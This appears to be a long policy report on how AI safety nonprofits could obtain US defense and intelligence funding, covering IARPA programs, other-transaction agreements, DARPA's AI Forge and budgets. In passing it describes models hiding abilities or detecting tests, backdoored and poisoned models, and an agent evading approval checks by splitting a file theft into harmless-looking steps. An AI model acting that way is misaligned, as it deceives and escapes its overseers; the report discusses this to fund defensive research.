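Rorvig's demand for moral principles is also more practical than the reply suggested. Leading developers already write down the values and limits they want a model to follow and train it on them, with imperfect results. But a military customer may not want those limits. The Department of War's strategy calls for models without usage policies that could restrict lawful military applications, and a model that refused such work on principle would presumably be just as unwelcome. Letting the military decide what counts as safe enough is a related danger, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns of a "race to the bottom" in how the government assesses these risks.

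### Complicity

Some people would refuse to take part even if they were sure that refusing made things slightly worse. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described the case of George, a chemist who needs work but opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on them, and if George turns it down, someone keener will take it. Williams thought that calculating the results leaves out the importance of a person's deepest commitments. The complaint about clean hands has little force against someone who doesn't accept that only results count.

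They still have to decide how much distance from military work is enough. Testing an interpretability idea for two weeks is very different from the work in George's laboratory or in SABER, where performers develop attacks the military could use. Rorvig would probably answer that the purpose matters more than the distance, and that a safety forum lends the military some of its good reputation by carrying the advertisement.

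A nonprofit can let its researchers follow their own consciences about applying to something like AICRAFT, because the work takes four hours and they can do it as outside consultants. It couldn't leave the choice to individuals if it took a DARPA award in its own name, because colleagues who objected would then be working for a military contractor.

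## IARPA's 2026 programs and the use of other transactions

IARPA's newest AI programs have little in common with TrojAI, which funded years of open research on hidden backdoors. In April 2026, the agency asked for software to help intelligence officers interpret satellite images, decode slang and work out where a video was filmed. Each prototype should take 12 to 18 months, and none of the programs is about AI assurance. They still matter to safety nonprofits because IARPA funds them through other transactions, a type of agreement that DARPA also uses and that a project can become eligible for if a nonprofit takes part.

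### Five programs for intelligence work

IARPA described the programs to possible proposers at a hotel outside Washington on January 7, 2026. The formal call followed on April 29, under what IARPA (2026) calls the Emerging Technology Accelerator. The programs are:

- ARCADE: an AI assistant that reads technical documents and suggests parts for electrical circuits.
- COSMIC: an AI agent system that answers intelligence questions using commercial satellite images and public location data.
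- DECIPHER: software that finds slang, jargon and code words in many languages and proposes definitions.
- LocUS: software that uses sound and pictures to work out where a video comes from.
- MOVES: software that helps clinicians diagnose a few neurological movement disorders from ordinary video.

The long-term goal of MOVES, which looks like medical research, is to assess the health of "individuals and populations" from open-source data. An intelligence agency would presumably want to do this with footage of foreign leaders. IARPA's examples of uses for LocUS include rescuing hostages and stopping human trafficking, but the same software could find a dissident's hiding place. Staff who would happily have worked on TrojAI might refuse to work on either program.

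COSMIC comes closest to a safety topic, since an agent that answers intelligence questions needs to be reliable. Separate teams will also test whether the prototypes in all five programs work. AIQ and TrojAI, by contrast, funded research on how to determine whether a system works.

The Interior Department's contracting office runs the competition for IARPA. The office plans to sign several prototype agreements, according to Govly's *Emerging Technology Accelerator (ETA) Program* (2026), a procurement database entry. Applicants send a short white paper, and IARPA invites some of them to write a full proposal. Sweetspot's *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30* (2026), from a similar database, says that universities can qualify and that IARPA does not expect classified proposals. Granted AI, a grant-search service, lists nonprofits as eligible for COSMIC but says the prime awardee must be based in the United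 States.

IARPA guaranteed it would accept white papers until May 27, four weeks after the call. After that, a program manager could stop accepting them once there were enough. IARPA gave no estimate of the money available, so a small applicant had to decide whether to write a proposal without knowing even roughly how many people the award would pay for.

### Has IARPA turned away from open research?

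There is good evidence that IARPA's approach has changed. In *ETA Proposers Day (ARCADE, COSMIC, DECIPHER, LOCUS, MOVES)* (2025), IARPA called the Accelerator a "new type of program" and said it wanted "lean, agile programs" with results that intelligence agencies could use directly. In mid-2026 the Accelerator was the only open call on IARPA's *R&D Opportunities* page. IARPA links the programs to "ODNI 2.0", a reorganization that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 along with plans to cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent.

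The shorter schedule is weaker evidence than it seems, because IARPA originally planned TrojAI for only two years. Accelerator projects can also be extended through option periods, depending on performance and the program's goals. IARPA still uses broad agency announcements, the older kind of call, and published one in August 2025 for End-Gen, a program on generating radio waveforms.

The change in purpose is clearer. TrojAI produced public datasets and more than a hundred papers on a problem that nobody knew how to solve, while the Accelerator's main product is working software for a known user. One group of programs is too little evidence to conclude that the change is permanent, but for now a safety nonprofit that wants IARPA to fund several years of open research on AI has no obvious program to apply to.

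### A marketplace for AI security

Another IARPA project, the Solutions Marketplace, does cover AI assurance. It opened on August 1, 2026 and collects five-minute videos in which organizations present their technology to intelligence agencies. IARPA (2026) invites nonprofits to take part and lists "Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Security" among the subjects. This includes detecting poisoned training data, protecting model weights, red-teaming, and "provable containment", which would be familiar to many safety researchers.

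A panel with at least one member each from government, industry and academia rates the videos monthly. Technical merit counts for 45 percent, impact on the intelligence mission for 30 percent, the definition of the problem for 15 percent and the pricing model for 10 percent. If an official then declares the idea "awardable", it stays in the Marketplace for two years. During that time, intelligence agencies and some other federal agencies can fund it without holding another competition.

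But an awardable rating brings no money by itself. An agency still has to find the video, want the work and have a budget for it. The Marketplace is too new for anyone to know how often this will happen. Still, making a video is much cheaper than writing a full proposal, and unsuccessful applicants get comments and can try again as often as they like.

A safety nonprofit should be careful about what it puts in the video, because anyone with a federal government email account can watch it and the only restrictive marking it can carry is a copyright notice. A group that has found a dangerous weakness in AI models could describe its testing method but should leave out the weakness.

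The Applied Research Institute, a nonprofit, manages the Marketplace. Washington Technology's *IARPA launches new acquisition marketplace* (2026) reports that the institute had set up similar projects elsewhere in government, but this was its first for the intelligence agencies. The institute earns its income by helping the government buy technology, so its success is weak evidence of how a donor-funded research group would fare.

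### Research agreements and prototype agreements

Other transactions are legally binding agreements that fall outside the usual contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. In 2017, Congress told the Pentagon to prefer them for science, technology and prototyping programs where appropriate.

Two sections of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, authorize the main types of other transaction. The U.S. Code's *Research projects* (section 4021) allows agreements for "basic, applied, and advanced research". It is meant for projects where a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement is "not feasible or appropriate", as the older version in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2371* puts it. Prototypes come under section 4022 and do not have to meet that condition.

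The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines prototypes broadly, including proofs of concept, models, processes, pilots and agile software development, so a prototype doesn't have to be a machine. A nonprofit that studies why language models sometimes hide their abilities during tests is doing research, but if it builds a tool that warns an agency when a particular model may be hiding them, the tool could be a prototype, even if much of the work is still research.

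The difference affects what the government expects to get. DARPA's *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026) groups prototype agreements with procurement contracts, as ways to acquire something for the government's direct benefit. A Pentagon prototype must also be directly relevant to the effectiveness of the department's people or to improving its equipment. (The same slides use "ETA" for an experimental transaction agreement under another law, which is unrelated to IARPA's Accelerator.)

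IARPA is outside the Pentagon and relies on a different law. Since December 2022, the Director of National Intelligence has been able to use both sections for intelligence work, in agreements of up to $75 million, without having to show that a prototype helps the military. Under the U.S. Code, the director must also delegate this power to the heads of the intelligence agencies. Before the delegation, civilian agencies such as the CIA were waiting for authority to sign these agreements, according to Federal News Network's *Intel agencies see ‘appealing’ use cases for OTAs*.

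The provision is now 50 U.S.C. 3024(m)(6). Older documents cite it as (n)(6) because Congress relettered the section in December 2025, as Counsel Stack's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* records. IARPA cites the new number as the authority for its Marketplace. The Accelerator presumably uses the same authority, although the Interior Department handles the awards.

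### What a nonprofit adds to a prototype project

An agency can sign a prototype agreement only if the project meets at least one of four conditions in section 4022(d):

- At least one "nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution" participates to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
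- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Congress added nonprofit research institutions to the first condition in December 2017. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, still includes them. The only change to section 4022 in 2025 corrected the spelling of two job titles. The law could change soon, because the *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, a draft of the next annual defense bill, lists an amendment to other transaction authority.

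The 2017 change probably helped large research institutes more than it would help a safety nonprofit. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, one that has not worked in the past year under a Pentagon contract requiring the full federal cost accounting standards. Almost any small nonprofit already meets that definition, so the added words matter more to institutes that do a lot of defense work and might not meet it.

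A nonprofit can be valuable to a defense company. A large contractor that wants to build a $6 million prototype without a qualifying partner will normally have to find $2 million from non-federal sources, such as its own funds. A nonprofit that does a significant part of the work removes that requirement. This gives the nonprofit some bargaining power, but not a lot, because the contractor could get the same benefit from a small software company.

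The nonprofit's participation must be "significant", but the statute does not set a minimum share of the budget. Pentagon guidance gives examples such as supplying an important new technology or doing a large part of the work. Two days of advice a month from a well-known safety researcher probably wouldn't be enough. A nonprofit that designs and runs the tests the whole project depends on has a much stronger case, even if its share of the money is small.

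### The rules that fall away

Most of the government's standard purchasing rules, which fill thousands of pages, don't apply to other transactions. This mainly helps organizations that have never worked for the government. DARPA tells them they can keep their own business processes and negotiate most of the terms. A nonprofit with one part-time bookkeeper may therefore not need to install a government-approved accounting system.

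But some of the rules protect the people who do the work. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a nonprofit can normally keep ownership of what it invents under a federal contract, grant or cooperative agreement, while the government gets a free license to use it. The act doesn't cover other transactions. The parties can copy its terms into their agreement, but a nonprofit that signs without reading the patent article may give up ownership of inventions it would have kept under a grant.

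The standard grant rules also do not apply, including those that help nonprofits recover overhead costs such as rent and accounting. AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary by an association of research universities, notes that Congress has barred the Pentagon from changing nonprofits' overhead rates without consulting researchers. That protection does little for a nonprofit with a fixed-price prototype agreement, which has to include its overhead in the price.

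Agencies that use other transactions must still hold competitions for prototype work as far as practicable and follow federal procurement ethics rules. The Government Accountability Office can inspect the records of prototype agreements worth more than $5 million, although a participant is exempt if none of its other agreements in the previous year gave the government audit access. Export controls and the rules on classified information apply to every kind of agreement.

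Anyone who does research with Pentagon money, including a nonprofit, also has to disclose it under any kind of award. The law in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure requirements for recipients of research and development funds* generally requires public documents about the research, such as papers, to state how much the department paid.

### Publication, ownership and milestones

The terms are negotiable, but negotiations start from model agreements that DARPA publishes. In *Other Transaction for Research*, DARPA invites proposers to mark their changes and explain them. It doesn't judge the proposal on these edits, but it can reject any of them. A large company can send a lawyer to argue over every article, but a small nonprofit should probably choose the two or three changes it cares about most.

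To protect its right to publish, a safety nonprofit should ask for a written statement that its work is fundamental research and a clause that lets the agency comment on a paper within a fixed time but not block it. An agency is more likely to agree to such a clause in a research agreement. If it is buying a prototype for its own use, it may not want outsiders to know how the prototype works or where it fails.

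Ownership of software and data may be easier to settle. IARPA encouraged Accelerator proposers to offer "unlimited rights", which let the government use, change and release the work for any purpose. Those who couldn't could offer "government purpose rights", which let the government and its contractors use the work for official purposes only. Unlimited rights would worry a company that wants to sell its software, but would matter little to a nonprofit that plans to give the code away. But they don't oblige the government to publish anything, so a nonprofit that wants the code to be public still needs the right to release it.

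The performer gets paid when it reaches milestones. DARPA's model prototype agreement, *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*, includes a schedule of tasks and payments. Under a fixed-price schedule, the performer gets an agreed amount for each completed task and doesn't have to justify every expense, but it has to cover its costs until it is paid.

A badly written milestone can also distort the research. If the milestone is "Detect 90 percent of hidden backdoors," an honest negative result would delay the nonprofit's payment. With "Test three detection methods on 200 models and report the results," the nonprofit is paid for careful work whatever it finds. Agencies often want the first kind, so the wording is worth negotiating before the project starts.

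### Consortia and follow-on production

Some prototype work goes through consortia. The government signs one large agreement with a group of companies, universities and other organizations, and a manager, often a nonprofit, runs the consortium. Members usually pay an annual fee. The manager sends an agency's request to the members, the agency chooses among their proposals, and the manager signs a smaller agreement with the winner. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* notes that other transactions can also support joint ventures and agreements that several agencies fund together.

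The manager can help a small nonprofit a great deal with paperwork. But some requests go only to members, so the nonprofit may have to pay before it can see whether it wants any of the work. Most consortia also focus on a particular military technology. Before paying a fee, a safety group should look at a year of past requests, if the manager will share them.

An agency can pay the participants in a prototype project to produce the prototype or keep it running without holding another competition, provided the original competition was genuine and the participants completed the prototype successfully. In a consortium, completing one project is enough, even if others are still running or have failed.

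Intelligence agencies must also consult the people who will use the product and survey comparable products already on sale. For software, they need a way to collect users' comments, and the supplier must provide the latest commercially available version with timely updates. Few research nonprofits want to maintain and support software for an intelligence agency, so a company would normally take over at this point.

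The four conditions in section 4022(d) no longer apply at the production stage. A defense company could therefore use a nonprofit's participation to qualify for the prototype agreement, then move to production without the nonprofit. If the nonprofit wants a continuing role, such as checking each new version for safety problems, it needs to secure that role in its subaward from the start. The subaward also needs to include any limits the nonprofit wants on how the tool is used, although an agency may refuse to accept them.

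### The types of award compared

The table covers the forms of award described so far, along with prizes and the Small Business Technology Transfer program (STTR). Under STTR, a small company holds the award but must work with a nonprofit research institution, which can be a university. The company does at least 40 percent of the work and the institution at least 30 percent. The program's legal authority expired in September 2025, so a nonprofit should check that an agency has an open STTR call before looking for a partner.

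| Award | Who may hold it | What it buys | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Any organization the call allows | Research or services the government needs | Often needs approval, unless the work is fundamental research |
| Grant | Usually a university or nonprofit, sometimes a company | Research with a public purpose | Normally free |
| Cooperative agreement | Usually the same as a grant | Research in which government staff take a substantial part | Normally free for fundamental research |
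| Other transaction for research (4021) | Any organization the call allows | Basic, applied or advanced research | Negotiable |
| Other transaction for prototype (4022) | Any organization, if the project meets one of the four conditions | A working demonstration, possibly followed by production | Negotiable, but agencies are more likely to want control |
| Subaward | An organization the prime chooses, within the call's limits | Part of the prime's project | Depends on the prime's agreement and on whether the nonprofit's part is fundamental research |
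| Prize | Entrants who meet the contest rules, usually US organizations, citizens or permanent residents | A result, after the entrant has paid to produce it | Depends on the contest rules |
| STTR | A small US company with a nonprofit research partner | Research that could lead to a product | Depends on the contract and the partners' agreement |

Prizes can be large. In December 2019, Congress authorized up to $5 million for an IARPA competition on detecting deepfakes.

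The 2026 office-wide call from DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office offers contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and both kinds of other transaction. A 2026 program on groups of AI systems that work without central control offers all of these except grants, according to DARPA's *HR001126S0010 Amendment 01*. The agency, not the proposer, normally makes the final choice of award type.

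### A ten-person nonprofit chooses

Suppose a nonprofit with ten staff and an annual budget of $2 million wants to test whether AI agents that summarize long documents report disagreements among their sources. The work would take four people 15 months and cost $900,000, or $60,000 a month. The nonprofit plans to publish the results and release the code.

A grant would suit the nonprofit best, and a cooperative agreement would be almost as good. The Information Processing Techniques Office, whose aims include reducing misalignment, accepts abstracts until June 22, 2027. The nonprofit should email the relevant program manager before writing an abstract, to avoid wasting time on a subject that nobody in the office wants to fund.

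If DARPA likes the idea but offers a prototype agreement instead, the nonprofit should be able to meet the first condition in section 4022(d) by itself, so it would not need to raise a third of the cost ($300,000) from donors to qualify. But the timing of the payments could be a serious problem.

Suppose the agreement has five milestones, three months apart, and pays $180,000 for each one a month after the nonprofit completes it. The nonprofit will have spent $240,000 by the time the first payment arrives. If the second milestone is two months late, an ordinary delay in research, the nonprofit will be $360,000 out of pocket before the next payment, which is more than two months of its entire budget.

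The nonprofit could ask for a payment at the start, since the law allows advance payments under other transactions. If DARPA paid $180,000 on the first day and nothing at the last milestone, the worst shortfall in this example would fall from $360,000 to $180,000. If DARPA refuses and no donor will lend the difference, the nonprofit should turn the agreement down.

The next best choice is a subaward, under which the nonprofit could test the agents for a company building a similar system. COSMIC might have been suitable, but it is probably too late for new teams to apply. A company that has already won an award might still need help with testing. The nonprofit should insist on monthly payment and on the right to publish its general method, even if the company's system stays private.

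STTR is a poor fit. The nonprofit can do at most 60 percent of the work, so if the budget is split in proportion to the work, the project would need at least $1.5 million for the nonprofit to receive $900,000. First awards are usually much smaller than that. The company would also need a product to sell, while the nonprofit wants to give its code away.

The Marketplace is worth trying once the nonprofit has a working version of its test. A good video might take a week of one person's time, and the panel's comments could be useful even if no agency offers money. If one does, the nonprofit can decide then whether it wants an intelligence agency as a customer.

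A small nonprofit will have some paperwork whichever agency it approaches. IARPA can reject a proposal if the required disclosures are missing, inaccurate or incomplete. The nonprofit is far too small to fall into the additional category of "covered institutions", which includes only those that receive more than $50 million a year. It still needs someone to collect accurate forms from its researchers and keep them up to date, and in an organization of ten people that will probably be the director.

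## AI Forge: safety topics funded through a nonprofit, for universities only

Nonprofits can apply to IARPA's 2026 programs, but few of those programs have much to do with AI safety. AI Forge, which DARPA launched the same year with two civilian agencies, pays for research on understanding AI models, keeping AI agents under control and protecting them from attack, all subjects that several safety nonprofits were set up to study. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, handles the money, but only universities and military academies can lead a project, so a safety nonprofit has to find a university to partner with.

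### From the AI Action Plan to the launch

In July 2025, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. One item called for DARPA to lead a technology program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NSF is a major federal funder of basic research at universities. CAISI, part of NIST, is the AI industry's main government contact for testing.

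CAISI is now called CAISSI. In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and checking foreign models for backdoors.

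The eight AI companies attended DARPA's January 2026 workshop to help choose the research problems. According to the program's guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies also took part, and the participants agreed on the challenges. DARPA mentions no universities or independent nonprofits attending, although universities were going to do the research.

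DARPA and NSF launched the program on June 1 with a list of 15 challenges and a request for information, which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Each university could send only one reply, authorized by its head of research or someone of similar rank, and DARPA received nearly 130. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), asked whether the university could support classified work, which defense companies it worked with, and whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. AI Forge is supposed to fund only fundamental research, so the first two questions suggest that DARPA was already thinking about who would use the results.

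DARPA argues that the program is needed because companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. This is more convincing for some of the challenges than others. A company can sell a chatbot without knowing how to keep an agent from carrying secrets between classified networks, but leading developers already have teams working on interpretability and control.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

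Many interpretability methods can show that a feature of the input was associated with a model's decision. DARPA wants methods that identify what inside the model caused the decision, so that an operator can predict what the model will do under stress. It also wants ways to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, when investigators can't see inside the model. Finally, it wants ways to generate explanations automatically without generating false ones, because a fluent but wrong explanation could make people trust a model too much.

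DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This definition includes alignment as well as the narrower sense of control that researchers at Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, set out in 2023. One challenge is to build models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for help. Another is to design tests that still predict a model's behavior in use after the model has learned to detect when it is being tested.

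The third theme, adversarial robustness, covers systems that keep working under deliberate attack. One of its challenges concerns the same problem that motivated TrojAI, but the goal is to develop training methods that limit the harm poisoned data can do, rather than to find trojans in a finished model.

### Two challenges in detail

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an AI agent can work without affecting anything outside it. DARPA's sandboxing challenge assumes that the agent may be untrustworthy, either because its goals have diverged from its operator's or because it behaves unpredictably on long tasks. Most safety research on control makes the same assumption. One of DARPA's examples is an AI scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior" and has to be stopped before it does physical or digital harm.

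Checking every action before the agent takes it would be safest, but slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check lasts two seconds, the checks add more than five and a half hours. If only the riskiest 1 percent need approval in advance, the checks add a little over three minutes, and the operators can monitor or spot-check the rest as the work proceeds. The main difficulty is sorting the actions correctly. An agent stealing a file might split the theft into small steps that all look harmless, so none would need approval.

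A safety researcher and a military commander would both want sandboxes that contain AI agents, but they might disagree about how much delay is acceptable. DARPA asks for containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", while someone mainly worried about a rogue agent might accept a large slowdown for stronger evidence that it can't escape. The military also has a special need for sandboxes that stop an agent working with data at several classification levels from leaking secrets between them.

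The challenge on continual learning is further from what a safety nonprofit would choose. Developers usually train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next version. A system that keeps learning from new data could adapt to an enemy's tactics during a battle, but the enemy could gradually corrupt it with misleading data. DARPA wants methods to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in conditions, remove what the system learned from bad data without retraining it from scratch, and keep the system from slowly degrading over months.

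Safety researchers have good reason to work on continual learning, because a model that changes after its safety tests may no longer behave as it did in them. Many of them would first ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but DARPA already "takes the position" that the operational benefits do. A team could propose better defenses, but a proposal to study whether some military systems should stop learning once they are in use would be a poor fit.

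DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second list is somewhat closer to safety researchers' interests. By late November, the program's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed nine challenges under four themes, including a new one, AI assurance. One challenge is to control AI systems that do research and development on their own. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most urgent problems in the field, since such systems could help build their successors.

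### How the money reaches a project

Riverside Research is a contract research institute, like SRI. It administers AI Forge through the following steps, which the software company that runs the program's website describes in GovSignals' *About AI Forge*:

1. Riverside sends the call for proposals to universities that have joined the program's forum.
2. Each interested university emails Riverside a five-page abstract with supporting forms.
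3. Riverside passes the abstracts to a governing council, which picks some of the teams for a "Pitch Day".
4. The teams present their ideas, in person if possible and at their own expense.
5. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
6. The researchers work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

This spares DARPA from negotiating separately with every university. Riverside, the nonprofit in the middle, runs the competition and signs the subcontracts, but it has little say over the research because the council decides which ideas get money. A safety group hoping for sympathy from a fellow nonprofit therefore has more reason to pay attention to the council.

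DARPA does not appear to have published a list of the council's members. The government sponsors include NSF, CAISI and IARPA, but also US Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the armed services, so military users probably have considerable influence. The role of the AI companies is less clear. They belong to the forum, which DARPA's *AI Forge* page describes as the body that will "identify, fund, and manage" the research. DARPA also reserved the right to show universities' replies to its June request to advisers from those companies, so a group that tests the companies' models and publishes unflattering results might hesitate to put an unpublished method in an abstract.

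### The first-cycle terms

DARPA described the projects in June, and Riverside ran the first call over the summer. Some of the terms changed in between.

| Term | DARPA's June request | First call |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per project | $750,000 to $3 million or more | At most $1.5 million, including overhead |
| Length | Up to a year | 12 months |
| Who must be a citizen or permanent resident | Lead researchers and other key staff | Lead and co-lead researchers |
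| License for results | Preferably a permissive one, such as MIT | Apache 2.0, or an equivalent the government approves |
| If a university submits twice | The last submission counts | The first valid submission counts |

The cap was half the upper figure in DARPA's announcement, but it did not have to cover computing. Applicants estimated their needs for cloud computing and commercial models separately, with no fixed limit if they could justify the amount. This is valuable to anyone who studies large models, because a $1.5 million project can spend nearly all its money on people.

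The rules on foreign staff are stricter than AIQ's but much looser than SABER's. A researcher on an H-1B visa could be a project's technical lead, though not its principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, had to fill in two forms and upload identification documents, and those involved in the pitch needed approval beforehand. Teams also had to meet the equivalent of the lowest CMMC cybersecurity level, although a university still working towards that level could apply.

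The research has to be fundamental, and DARPA told universities that would not share their intellectual property not to participate. The AI companies in the forum can therefore use the results. A safety nonprofit that develops a better way to monitor agents would probably be glad if those companies adopted it. However, DARPA hypothesizes that the research will also speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, which raises the same objection as SABER and AICRAFT.

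### How a safety nonprofit could take part

The lead institution has to be a US university or military academy. It can include subawardees, consultants and industry partners if Riverside approves them. The published answers to applicants exclude national laboratories, FFRDCs, UARCs and federal agencies outside academia. They don't mention independent nonprofits, so a safety nonprofit can presumably join as a partner. Its funding would then come through Riverside and the university, and it would probably have to meet conditions from both.

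Suppose a nonprofit with eight staff has a promising way to detect when an AI agent is working around its restrictions. It wants $300,000, a fifth of the maximum budget, to pay two researchers for a year. It first needs a professor who is a citizen or permanent resident and can spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. The professor then has to persuade the university to endorse the idea. This may be hard because a university can submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, and its own AI researchers will have other ideas they want to submit.

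Even then, the odds are poor. The program's website listed 129 participating institutions in late August, and DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If every institution applied in a cycle and six won, fewer than 5 percent would succeed. The nonprofit could improve its chances by joining more than one university's proposal. The rules let universities do this as subawardees, and the published answers don't bar a nonprofit from doing the same, but each professor should know about the other proposals.

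The nonprofit should also ask Riverside whether a member of the nonprofit's staff could be a co-lead. The answers allow co-leads from different universities but don't cover other employers. If nonprofit staff can't be co-leads, the person who invented the method might not be allowed to present it on Pitch Day, because only leads and co-leads can speak for the team.

Safety researchers employed by universities have an easier path. The August list included MIT, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, which has a well-known center for research on human-compatible AI. It did not include Stanford or Princeton. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, a university can apply to join the forum without an existing federal contract, so a professor at an unlisted university could ask its research office to apply before the next call.

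A nonprofit that wants to lead its own project can still apply to the office-wide call from the Information Processing Techniques Office, which also runs AI Forge, but it would not get the computing that the forum provides.

### Should only universities lead?

In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge argues that companies have huge models and the computers to run them, while universities do deep research and train the country's future talent. AI Forge is meant to support work that needs both. Independent nonprofits can also do deep research, but they produce few PhD graduates. Funding students makes sense if DARPA wants more people who can work on these problems in ten years.

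A legal argument also favors universities, although DARPA doesn't make it. Pentagon guidance and ITAR both protect fundamental research better at universities than at independent nonprofits, so a program that promises open results will have fewer disputes if universities do most of the work.

Administrative convenience is a weaker reason for the restriction. Universities have contracts offices and long experience with government terms, and a one-year project doesn't have time for six months of negotiation. But DARPA could ask nonprofits whether they can sign a subcontract within 30 days, as it asked the universities, and turn down those that can't. NSF's general rules allow nonprofit research organizations to apply for grants, so its involvement doesn't explain the restriction either.

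The main argument against the restriction is that it excludes people because of their employer. Redwood produced some of the best-known work on AI control but could not lead a project on the subject under these rules, while a university professor with no record in the field could. Full-time staff at a nonprofit might also get more done in 12 months than a professor who has one day a week for the project and students who need time to learn the subject.

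Independence from AI companies also matters. The companies helped to choose the research problems, and DARPA tells them that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, so they can influence the methods that others will use to check their products. An independent nonprofit might be more willing to propose a test that the companies would dislike. But some safety nonprofits also depend on AI companies for funding or access to models, and many professors are happy to criticize the industry.

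DARPA has a good case for giving universities most of the money, but a weak one for preventing nonprofits from leading any of the projects. AIQ shows that DARPA can run an AI assurance program without such a rule. The restriction also fits poorly with the program's publicity. *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, a letter that an AE Studio researcher shared on LessWrong to "help spread the word", asked readers to start thinking about how they would address the challenges. Readers who worked at independent nonprofits could not submit a response to DARPA's request.

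### The first awards

In late August, the program's website showed no active projects and no published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners since then, and no safety nonprofit seems to have publicly said it is a partner. The first call has closed, so the council may have chosen teams that are still negotiating their subcontracts. The second cycle also looks late, because in late November the website still listed October 23 as the date for publishing the next schedule.

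Even after the awards are public, it may be hard to tell whether any of the money reaches a safety nonprofit. Federal reporting rules generally require the holder of a contract or grant to disclose the organizations it pays directly, but not the ones those organizations pay. If the usual rules apply, federal spending records should include Riverside's payments to universities but probably not a university's payment to a nonprofit. Outsiders would have to learn about that payment from the partners or from the acknowledgments in their papers.

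## How large the budgets are and how much can reach a nonprofit

DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 was almost $4.8 billion. It has recently spent around $320 million a year on AI research, but it doesn't publish how much of that goes to AI assurance. IARPA's budget is secret. Five awards of known size from DARPA's AIQ and SABER programs range from $1.8 million to $4.7 million. An award of that size is large for a ten-person nonprofit, but much smaller than what the largest safety nonprofits get from their donors.

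### DARPA's total

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of its research budget lines.

| Type of spending | 2025 actual | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366 | 358 | 388 |
| Applied research | 1,520 | 2,083 | 2,099 |
| Advanced technology development | 2,254 | 2,219 | 2,439 |
| Management and support | 269 | 129 | 113 |
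| Total | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |

The 2026 total includes $467 million from the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025. DARPA's regular budget was the other $4.32 billion. The department asked for no similar supplement for 2027, so its request, which Congress can change, would raise the regular budget by 17 percent but the total by only 5 percent.

Basic research fell from 15 percent of DARPA's budget in 2021 to 7 percent in 2026. Of the extra $467 million, $250 million went to a budget line for manufacturing, supply chains and logistics, and $12.5 million went to basic research.

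### Finding AI in the budget

DARPA has no budget line for AI alone. In 2026 it replaced its 13 research lines with eight new ones, two of which hold two-thirds of its money, so spending on any one subject is hard to track from year to year.

AIQ and SABER probably drew on a $365 million line for information technology in 2025. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists one project under that line that includes work on measuring generative AI and on the robustness of battlefield AI, along with algorithms against money laundering and forecasts of mineral markets. The project has since moved, apparently to the line called "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", since Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives its new code as MSL-05. Some assurance work also comes under basic research, but HigherGov gives no separate sum for it.

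The National Science and Technology Council's annual report on government computing research, the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), lists DARPA's AI research at $322 million in 2024, an estimated $324 million in 2025, and $242 million in the request for 2026. The drop of a quarter may not have happened, because the council notes that agencies tend to spend more on high-priority computing research than they request. DARPA also reported an estimated $262 million for cybersecurity in 2025, which could include some research on attacks against AI. The National Science Foundation, which also funds nonprofits, requested $412 million for AI in 2026, even after a large proposed cut.

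The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), a summary of the 2027 request, gives much larger figures. The department wants $58.5 billion for AI and the command systems that will use it. Of this, $46 billion is for AI infrastructure and depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill. Only $2.2 billion is for AI research and development across the whole department. That is still almost four times the $582 million in the council's report for DARPA and the rest of the department in 2026, but the two documents probably define AI research differently.

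One percent of $58.5 billion is $585 million, more than twice what DARPA requested for all its AI research in 2026. So AE Studio was right that the government could outspend private donors on alignment if it chose to.

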